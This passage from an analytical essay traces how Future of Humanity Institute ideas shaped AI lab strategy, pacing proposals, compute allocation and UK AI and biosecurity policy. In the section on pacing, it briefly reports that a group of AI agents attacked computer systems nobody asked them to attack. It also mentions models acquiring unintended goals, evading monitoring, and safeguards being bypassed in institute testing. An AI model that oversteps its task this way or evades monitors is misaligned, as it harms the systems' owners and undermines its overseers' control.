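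OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In these arrangements, as in Shevlane's proposals, outsiders study a model that stays with the lab. Shevlane wanted chosen outsiders to have deeper access than customers, and said that structured access would go well with external audits and red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses).

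Structured access, though, mainly protects the public from the model's users, so the lab decides what outsiders may do and monitors them. An outside evaluator is there to check the lab, so the evaluator needs to see how the lab itself behaves, and the lab has to give up some control over what the evaluator says in public. Someone who started from Shevlane's paper would have had to reverse its main relationship, in which the lab oversees outsiders, to arrive at METR's position inside Anthropic.

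Bank supervision already provides that relationship, and Anthropic chose it as its comparison. OpenAI's agreements, whose scope is settled in advance, look more like an audit. Supervisors and auditors were working inside companies long before FHI existed, so the labs could have borrowed from them without FHI's influence. GovAI may have had an indirect influence, since its researchers had studied how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. A planning document that drew on this work, or an adviser who brought it to either lab, would be much better evidence of influence than the resemblance.

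The comparison with banks makes the labs look more accountable than they are. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't tell them to leave, but Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

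## Differential technological development in lab strategy statements

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It concerns which research a lab does and how much of it the lab shares, an earlier choice than how to control an existing model through an interface. A lab that follows the principle should be able to say which work it slows, which it speeds up, and by how much.

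A lab can speed up both dangerous capabilities and safeguards and still follow the principle, as long as it speeds up the safeguards more. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in 36 months and an adequate safeguard in 48, leaving 12 months without protection. If a lab brings the capability forward by 6 months and the safeguard by 10, the unprotected period shrinks to 8 months. If it brings both forward by 6 months, the period stays at 12. Delaying the capability by a year instead would eliminate the unprotected period without extra safety research. Nobody can observe these dates in advance, so a lab's claim to follow the principle rests on its guess about what would have happened without the lab.

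The fullest account of how to apply the idea came from outside the labs, in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three co-authors, including Sandberg and Dafoe. The paper credits the idea to Bostrom and turns it into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. It distinguishes *safety technologies*, which make a risky technology itself less harmful, from *defensive technologies*, which protect people against its effects, and *substitutes*, which provide similar benefits at lower risk. For coal power, these might be carbon capture, sea walls and solar panels, respectively. Bostrom's examples from biology were mostly defensive technologies. AI labs usually mean safety technologies, in the form of safeguards for the models they are building.

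### What the labs wrote

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the closest any leading lab came to Bostrom's wording. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, wrote that a key goal was to "differentially accelerate this safety work", though it didn't mention Bostrom. It sorted its research into capabilities, methods for making models behave well, and tests of whether those methods work. It said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

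Anthropic still did the capabilities research it withheld, so this policy slows other labs but not Anthropic. It also protects trade secrets. Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research is somewhat better evidence that it meant what it wrote. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to criticize and correct its own answers according to written principles. The method reduces the need for human feedback, which competitors also had to pay for. Publishing it helped Anthropic's reputation and recruitment, but a company concerned only with secrecy would not have published it.

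Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is its decision not to release an early version of its chatbot, Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly drew a huge audience. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This case is more informative than most because caution conflicted with revenue. However, Anthropic gave this account about a year after the decision and six days before Claude's public launch. With few staff and no product, it may also have had practical reasons to wait.

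OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to share safety research while publishing less of its other research. OpenAI's later strategy posts are less consistent. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), Sam Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, but he restated Bostrom's principle by calling it important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases".

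In the same post, Altman also argued for reaching AGI early. He thought a slow transition from AGI to much more powerful systems would be safest, and that an early start made a slow transition more likely. If AGI arrives late, the world will have accumulated more chips, a surplus called a *compute overhang*, and developers could immediately run AGI on an enormous scale. This argument reverses the usual advice by speeding up the dangerous technology now to slow its most dangerous stage later. It works only if chips remain scarce in the meantime. In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production, which would weaken his case for starting early.

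By March 2025 OpenAI had moved further from holding work back. In "How we think about safety and alignment", it described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and linked its earlier caution over GPT-2 to its old expectation of a sudden jump. OpenAI now argued that if progress is continuous, society learns to manage each system by using it. On this view, deployment improves safety, and a lab that delays too long loses the chance to learn.

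Google DeepMind published a 145-page research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. Rohin Shah and colleagues concentrated on two dangers: people misusing a model, and models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They proposed security, restricted access and monitoring to counter misuse. To address unintended goals, they wanted AI to help people supervise AI whose work is too complicated to check unaided, with further controls in case the supervision fails. They also considered the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, leaving little time to react, and proposed having AI do more of the safety research so that it speeds up too.

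The plan by Shah and colleagues follows the protective half of the principle but does not set a schedule for slowing capabilities. Dafoe co-authored both the plan and the 2022 paper on differential technology development, so he knew Bostrom's idea very well and had argued publicly for both halves.

| Statement | Relation to the principle | What it speeds up | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Other words, close to the name | Safety research | Publication of capabilities research |
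| OpenAI, February 2023 | Other words, then reversed | Safety relative to capabilities, but also the arrival of AGI | The stage after AGI |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Partly reversed | Learning from released models | Releases that look too risky |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other words, protective half only | Oversight, monitoring and security | Nothing on a fixed schedule |

None of the four presents its strategy as an application of Bostrom's principle. The labs also had commercial reasons to publish less. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had begun to delay some of its more strategic papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. Three years earlier, DeepMind had published its Chinchilla study, which showed how to train a better language model with the same amount of computing. Wasil and colleagues think it may have increased the number of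 groups able to build powerful models. Withholding the study would therefore have had an effect consistent with Bostrom's principle, even if DeepMind had done so for commercial reasons.

### Safety methods that improved the product

The principle assumes that people can tell protective work from dangerous work. The standard counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and the former FHI researcher Jan Leike, showed in 2017 that the method could teach a system goals that are hard to write down. They saw it as safety research.

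Training with human feedback, a safety technique, also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and evaluators preferred that model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

Anthropic addressed the dispute in its 2023 statement and maintained that RLHF "really" was safety research. It argued that later techniques such as Constitutional AI depended on RLHF, and that a method that makes models both safer and more useful gives developers a reason to invest in safety. This shows that RLHF had some value for safety. To satisfy the principle of differential technological development, RLHF would need to have helped safety more than capabilities, and Anthropic didn't compare the two.

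Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, came closer to a comparison in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research" (2023). He argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, so RLHF brought commercial chatbots forward only a little. That is plausible, since simply training a model on examples of good answers already helps a lot. But Shevlane and Dafoe ruled out this kind of excuse for publishing, and a lab could also use it to justify its capabilities work.

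### Computing power for safety

A lab's allocation of computing power roughly indicates its priorities and is easier to measure than progress. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years.

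The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, when the company was about to expand rapidly. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

OpenAI apparently missed even that target. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came near 20% and that managers repeatedly rejected its requests for more. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Other OpenAI employees continued to work on safety, so the team's budget was only part of the company's effort. But OpenAI still gave product development priority for chips, even though a former FHI researcher led the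 programme and the target was public.

Anthropic later published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI used about 12%. The denominator excludes computing used to serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing, safety work would account for about 3% of the total.

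A low safety share doesn't prove that Anthropic neglects safety, because some safety research needs many people and few chips. The figure also covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. This suggests that competition keeps the safety share lower than Anthropic would like, though it may also be a convenient explanation.

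Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose basing a slowdown on such figures. Each company would log its computing jobs and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing serves customers. A lab could then keep using its chips and earning money while its research slowed. They warn that their basic accounting method is too easy to cheat, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them.

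### Anthropic's move to the frontier

Anthropic's handling of the early Claude suggested that the company would not be the first to show the public a new level of capability, but its 2023 strategy never stated such a rule. Anthropic wrote that a safety lab needed models close to the most capable in existence, because some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems and some safety methods work only on large models. It also promised to make "every effort" to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

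In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that it outperformed competing models on most common tests. Critics thought the company had abandoned a promise. A summary posted with *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given investors, staff and others the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and that Anthropic never clearly acknowledged a change. Private impressions are hard to verify, and Anthropic's written strategy allowed either course. Still, the release should count against the view that the principle of differential technological development restrained Anthropic.

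In notes on *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak objects that the company barely discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees all gain when a lab accelerates, so a claim that Anthropic will resist these incentives needs a much longer defence. He also asks why competitors would take any notice of the safety research Anthropic publishes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, answers the second question. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

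Amodei denies that his strategy means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in practice it involves building more capable models in order to influence how others build theirs, and the principle of differential technological development permits this if the influence is large enough. Bostrom's own 2002 remarks on the advantages of early superintelligence allow a similar argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic makes other companies race towards both better practices and superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei accepts that a company in second place can encourage good practices.

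Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, and the early Claude is probably one example. To justify leading, though, he would have to show that the improvement in other labs' safety outweighed the acceleration Anthropic caused, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Pacing

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should limit how fast capabilities advance "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He cited two developments from the preceding months: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

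This is in substance differential technological development, since it involves both slowing dangerous technology and speeding up protective work. Amodei thinks a delay is worthwhile only if researchers can use the time for protective work. He therefore thinks the pause that many people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

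Pacing is narrower than Bostrom's idea because it concerns a single technology and its safeguards, whereas Bostrom wanted to reorder technologies in general. It is also more demanding, because it needs competing companies, and eventually competing countries, to accept common limits. Amodei proposes this even though he considers a pause infeasible, much as Bostrom doubted that bans would hold. Events of 2026 explain the timing of Amodei's essay much better than Bostrom's 2002 paper does. But Anthropic had written about differential acceleration in 2023, so the idea may have influenced the kind of response Amodei proposed.

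On 30 November, Amodei announced steps Anthropic would take alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

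Anthropic was unusually specific about what it slowed, what it sped up and for how long. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei arguing that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, six weeks is a real concession. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and they rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement.

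The delay should also be judged against the company's pace of development. The non-profit evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei published his September essay while METR was still collecting the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Both differential technological development and ordinary trade secrecy would justify these redactions.

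OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the opposite choice about disclosure. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from these data that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

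Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on this measure, called *pretraining loss*, and on others. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. This is probably the most exact version of Bostrom's principle that a leading lab has put forward, because it would delay the dangerous technology until a named protective one exists. Pachocki did not commit OpenAI to a particular limit.

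Measuring progress this way is hard because labs divide text into pieces of different sizes, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. One lab's model might read a word as a single piece with an error of 2, while another splits the word in half and has an error of 1 on each piece. The second model would look twice as good, although both predict the word equally well.

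Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives rewards. According to his figures, as given in a Chinese report on the essay, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on a general index of capability, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model.

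His third objection illustrates a general problem with the principle, which is that people can't easily foresee the effects of slowing something down. If labs limit pretraining, they may put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Slowing one part of AI development could therefore speed up a more dangerous part. He recommends also tracking the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it accelerates AI research. Sandbrink and colleagues thought, more generally, that prediction was sometimes possible, and that changing the relative speed of technologies could still help after a harmful one had begun to spread.

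Others think pacing is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland and Amodei both want AI to be made safe before it becomes dangerous, but they disagree about how long safety research will take, and Bostrom's principle can't settle that question.

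### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, developed a version of the idea that gives AI labs a much smaller role. In "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he called it "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. The last term connects it by name to Bostrom's principle. Buterin himself added the emphasis on decentralization, which draws more on cryptography and open-source software than on FHI.

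Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make attacks harder in physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. His examples include cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics and software that can be proved free of certain flaws. In Sandbrink's terms these are mostly defensive technologies, which still protect people if a lab's own safeguards fail. Buterin also thinks a single careful company staying ahead of everyone else would be dangerous in itself because it would concentrate so much power, although some readings of Bostrom would treat that lead as a solution.

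The defensive technologies d/acc favours, such as better ventilation and more secure software, could take decades to spread, while many AI researchers expect superintelligence much sooner. Buterin addressed this problem in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025). He first suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he favoured the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Each set of signatures would authorise either all the chips or none, so that no government could use them to switch off only its rivals' chips.

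## UK policy from 2014 to 2026

FHI's researchers advised the British government as well as the labs. The government could regulate research, pay for defences and, from 2023, test AI models itself. Sandberg writes that the Oxford Martin School, the institute's first funder, wanted research that could change the world and supported efforts to reach policymakers. FHI mostly advised officials to take rare catastrophes seriously, and gave much less advice on whether anyone should publish a dangerous finding.

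### First advice to ministers and Parliament

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014, on innovation and risk, included a chapter by two Oxford researchers. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) argued that humanity has more to fear from its own inventions than from nature. People have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, they would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving this long. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving the risks from new technologies.

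The chapter doesn't name any of FHI's three ideas. It recommends that the government include existential risks, among them long-term risks from AI, in its horizon scanning, its risk assessments and the research it supports. A case study in the chapter, by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, comes closest to the unilateralist's curse. They point out that a single country, or even a rich individual, could decide to alter the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. But they don't discuss the curse's central point about the most optimistic actor, although a draft of the paper on the curse had been available since 2013.

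The Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), published the same year, was more specific. It proposed keeping dangerous research from malicious people, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and giving a government body oversight of publicly funded research in the riskiest areas. It also called for funding for vaccines and antiviral drugs that could quickly be adapted to new diseases. These proposals cover both halves of differential technological development, though the brief also does not use that term.

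FHI researchers then began to appear regularly in Parliament. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) lists FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt among the witnesses at a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI that May. Bostrom spoke at a meeting on AI safety in July 2017, according to *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, published by the APPG for Future Generations, an informal group of members of both Houses. He also gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the committee's report by the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, says that he didn't go into the risks but that FHI's written evidence was explicit about them. The think tank urged the Lords to accept FHI's offer of help, which suggests that the evidence had made little impression.

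### Information hazards and a rule against undercutting

FHI's term "information hazards" appeared in evidence to Parliament in September 2019. A parliamentary committee was examining the government's approach to infectious diseases and biological weapons, and FHI's Cassidy Nelson had gathered 15 specialists in Oxford to prepare a response. *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019) states that dual-use research can create risk by "spreading information hazards" and cites the 2018 paper by FHI's Lewis and colleagues.

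They wanted someone to check dual-use research when scientists apply for funding, do the experiments and publish. They wrote that British scientists, funders and journal editors had little idea who was responsible for these checks. But their four recommendations were about institutions: the government should appoint a liaison between biologists and the security services, make a Home Office minister responsible for dual-use research, and set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council and a national centre.

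A year later, Bostrom made a proposal much closer to FHI's theory. The government had asked for evidence for its Integrated Review, a long-term plan for security and foreign policy. Bostrom (2020), in *Integrated Review*, recommended a "no-undercut" principle for dual-use research. If one funder in a group refused to support a project for security reasons, the others would refuse too, and journals would do the same with papers, so researchers could no longer get around a refusal by going to another funder or journal.

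This is effectively a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, though it isn't called one. Suppose five funders each have a 0.16 chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project. If the project's leader can ask them all, the chance that at least one approves it is 0.58. Under Bostrom's rule the first answer is final, so the chance falls to 0.16. The drawback is that a good project, which each funder would approve with probability 0.84, also gets only one attempt. Applicants would also learn which funder was the most lenient and go there first.

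Bostrom also wanted a few licensed companies to make synthetic DNA for everyone else, so that fewer people would own DNA synthesis machines. Biologists would still get the DNA they needed, but the companies could check each order, an arrangement that resembles structured access to an AI model. He advised the government to push for this licensing scheme "discreetly". He didn't explain why, but he may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to the machines.

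### Extreme risks after the pandemic

By 2021 the pandemic had given this group of researchers a much larger audience. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), published that June by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, set out what the government should do about extreme risks and what much of it would cost. Ord and all three contributors on biosecurity were at FHI. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung, a GovAI co-founder who by then worked for OpenAI, contributed to the chapter on AI.

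The proposal that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) promoted hardest in these years was for a government Chief Risk Officer. Departments would manage the risks in their own areas, the officer would hold them to account, and an independent institute would check the work of both. FHI's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) described this plan, and Ord gave it to a House of Lords inquiry. The same structure is standard practice in industry, where managers call it "three lines of defence", so the proposal did not come from any of the three ideas.

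*Future Proof* recommends some restraint in sharing information. Ord and colleagues warn that teams looking for weaknesses in the country's defences may find new ones, and say they should think carefully before publishing them. They want more caution about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, partly because hostile people could misuse the results, and they ask for "similar caution" with dual-use AI research. Yet they also propose spending about £35 million a year on computing for researchers, partly to build open-source alternatives to commercial AI models, so in 2021 they evidently did not think openness in AI was dangerous in general.

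The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning heard 85 witnesses, including Nelson, who told it in February that, as far as she knew, no minister had yet taken charge of dual-use research. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), came out in December and called for a Chief Risk Officer and for official risk assessments that looked more than two years ahead. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, FHI's counterpart in Cambridge, noted that both recommendations had appeared in its own reports and FHI's. The committee did not reach them entirely independently, because one member, Lord Rees, had co-founded the Cambridge centre and another, Lord Browne, was a visiting researcher there.

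The committee, whose inquiry was the best-known in Britain to hear from FHI, asked the government to publish more. It found that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily", so councils, volunteers and businesses couldn't get the plans they needed in an emergency. This position contrasts with concern about information hazards, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom, who had also warned against clumsy secrecy.

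Ministers were paying attention to the institute. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, the minister then responsible for resilience, wrote that the government needed "to follow and understand the work of organisations like" FHI. The quotation appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing that Ord co-wrote. On 22 September the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech on climate change at the United Nations. The same day, the government published its National AI Strategy, saying it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The government promised to work with researchers and security officials on catastrophic risks, but did not ask labs to withhold anything.

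The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 took up several proposals that FHI's researchers had made since 2019, including the leadership council. The table compares the main recommendations of these years with what the government did.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | Government action | Link to FHI's three ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Nelson and colleagues | Announced in June 2023 | None |
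| Minister for dual-use research | Nelson and colleagues | Lead minister for biological security as a whole, June 2023 | Information hazards, indirectly |
| No-undercut rule for funders and journals | Bostrom | Not in the 2023 strategy | Unilateralist's curse |
| Screening of all DNA orders | Ord and colleagues | Voluntary guidance, October 2024 | Slight |
| Genetic tests that detect unknown germs | Bostrom | Pilot projects | Differential technological development |
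| Chief Risk Officer | Ord and colleagues | A Head of Resilience without statutory powers | None |
| Computing for AI safety and public benefit | Ord and colleagues | £300 million for a national AI research facility, announced by November 2023 | Differential technological development, in part |
| No AI in the command of nuclear weapons | Ord and colleagues | Promise to keep political control of them in human hands, June 2022 | None |
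| Lower discount rate, giving future people more weight | Ord and colleagues | No public change | None |

The government mostly adopted proposals for new posts, committees and equipment, often in a weaker form. It did not adopt the one proposal that would have stopped scientists from publishing when others judged that they should not. It declined to create the proposed national centre in March 2021, but in 2025 it announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, whose main work is on animal disease.

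Sam Hilton has tried to estimate how much the campaigners contributed. He ran the APPG for Future Generations from 2019 to early 2021, took part in Nelson's workshop and worked on *Future Proof*. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, written as weeatquince (2025), he considers together the creation of the Lords committee and the government's promise to review how it assessed risk. He credits his group with half of the outside work behind them, and thinks there was a 67% chance that they would not have happened without it. These are one participant's guesses about his own work, though he has lowered his rating of the practical effect from high to medium. He writes that official assessments have become more detailed and look five years ahead for some risks, but that the public risk register still leaves out very unlikely disasters, including those from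 AI.

### The summit year

AI became a priority for the prime minister only in 2023. In April, Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. In June it chose Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". By September the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" to mean the most capable general-purpose models.

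The term "frontier" had appeared in July 2023 in "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper proposing safety standards and government oversight for models that might have dangerous abilities. Anderljung and other GovAI researchers wrote it with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, including Leung. The paper is a good example of GovAI's influence on how officials talked about AI, but the labs had helped to write it and were using the term themselves.

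The government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* on 27 October 2023, days before its international summit at Bletchley Park. The document describes nine practices that companies might adopt voluntarily. Several of them bear on what a lab releases and to whom:

- **Responsible capability scaling.** A company decides in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or pause.
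- **Model reporting and information sharing.** It tells the government about its models, including some things it would not tell the public.
- **Security for model weights.** It protects the finished model from theft.
- **Monitoring for misuse.** It watches how customers use a model and responds when they abuse it.
- **Reporting of vulnerabilities.** It gives outsiders a way to tell it about flaws.

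The second, third and fourth practices make most sense for a lab that hosts its own model, so they presuppose something like structured access. But OpenAI had by then been selling hosted access for more than three years. The idea of responsible scaling came most directly from Anthropic, which had published its own scaling policy that September after working with the evaluators who later became METR. Vulnerability reporting is a computer security practice. None of the nine headings mentions information hazards, the unilateralist's curse or differential technological development.

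The government also published a discussion paper on the risks, in which it explained that labs might do too little about safety because they compete with each other and because some of the harm they cause falls on others. Dafoe had given the same reasons in GovAI's 2018 agenda. The paper didn't include the unilateralist's curse, which would have been a further reason.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In it, they agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks and called on developers to be more open about their plans for managing them, but they did not ask anyone to withhold a model.

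Sixteen companies made a stronger commitment in May 2024 at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. They promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. They also promised to explain publicly how they were doing this, except where an explanation would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. This exception covers both information hazards and trade secrets, and each company decides which of them justifies withholding an explanation.

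### What the AI Security Institute withholds

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests companies' models, often before release, so it regularly learns things that could help an attacker.

The UK's AI Safety Institute explained its approach to disclosure in February 2024. It keeps the details of its tests confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. It publishes some of its findings but withholds material that is proprietary, sensitive or important to national security. Only the last two categories clearly concern danger to the public, since withholding proprietary material protects companies. Shevlane and Dafoe had tried to weigh how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders, but the institute's explanation gives no method for doing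 this.

The UK AI Safety Institute has varied what it publishes. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. The same month it reported how five models had performed on questions about chemistry, biology and hacking, but identified them only by colours. It named the models when it published joint tests with its American counterpart later that year, covering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

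When the UK's AI Security Institute finds a way around a model's safeguards, it tells the developer first so that the developer can fix the weakness, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had received more than a dozen detailed reports of such weaknesses from the institute and had used them to strengthen its defences.

The AI Security Institute has concentrated on making open-weight models safer rather than on preventing their release. In August 2025 it described open weights as valuable for research, competition and transparency, but warned that developers lose control of them. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can fix every copy. The institute's researchers have worked on safeguards for such models, for example by joining EleutherAI in an experiment that removed dangerous biology from training data. In December 2025 the institute reported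 that open models were only about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so any protection from keeping a model closed would not last long.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by independent authors with the institute as secretariat, took a similar view. It covers both the benefits of open weights and the fact that a release cannot be reversed. Other parts of the government were encouraging open models. In July 2025 ministers announced a scheme, with money from Meta, to bring AI specialists into government to build public services with open-source models. This overall position is close to the marginal-risk approach of Kapoor and his colleagues, and less restrictive than the one GovAI had argued for in 2023.

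The AI Safety Institute depends on companies for access to closed models. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the government early or priority access. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had still not let the institute test models before release. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, told *Politico* that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Joint tests later that year showed that it was possible, but the arrangement remained voluntary.

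### From Oxford to Whitehall

Leung's career is the most important for tracing FHI's influence on the British government. After GovAI she went to OpenAI, and by June 2021, according to *Future Proof*, she was also on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. She joined the taskforce in October 2023. Its second progress report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), came out that month and has a chapter on building an AI research team inside government. She became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

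*Future Proof* had recommended bringing more technical AI expertise into government, and Leung, one of its contributors, later provided some of that expertise at the taskforce. She joined after more than two years at OpenAI, so her background explains equally well how FHI's ideas or a lab's working habits could have reached the institute.

Other links between FHI and the UK government were looser. Anderljung was seconded from GovAI to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. Ord advised the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and the Government Office for Science without joining any of them. Nelson moved from FHI to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which lobbies the government.

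Many of the institute's other leaders had no such connection. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had run part of the prime minister's private office and worked on the response to Covid-19. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People with this experience already knew why some findings should be kept secret.

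### Covid-19, ChatGPT and the labs

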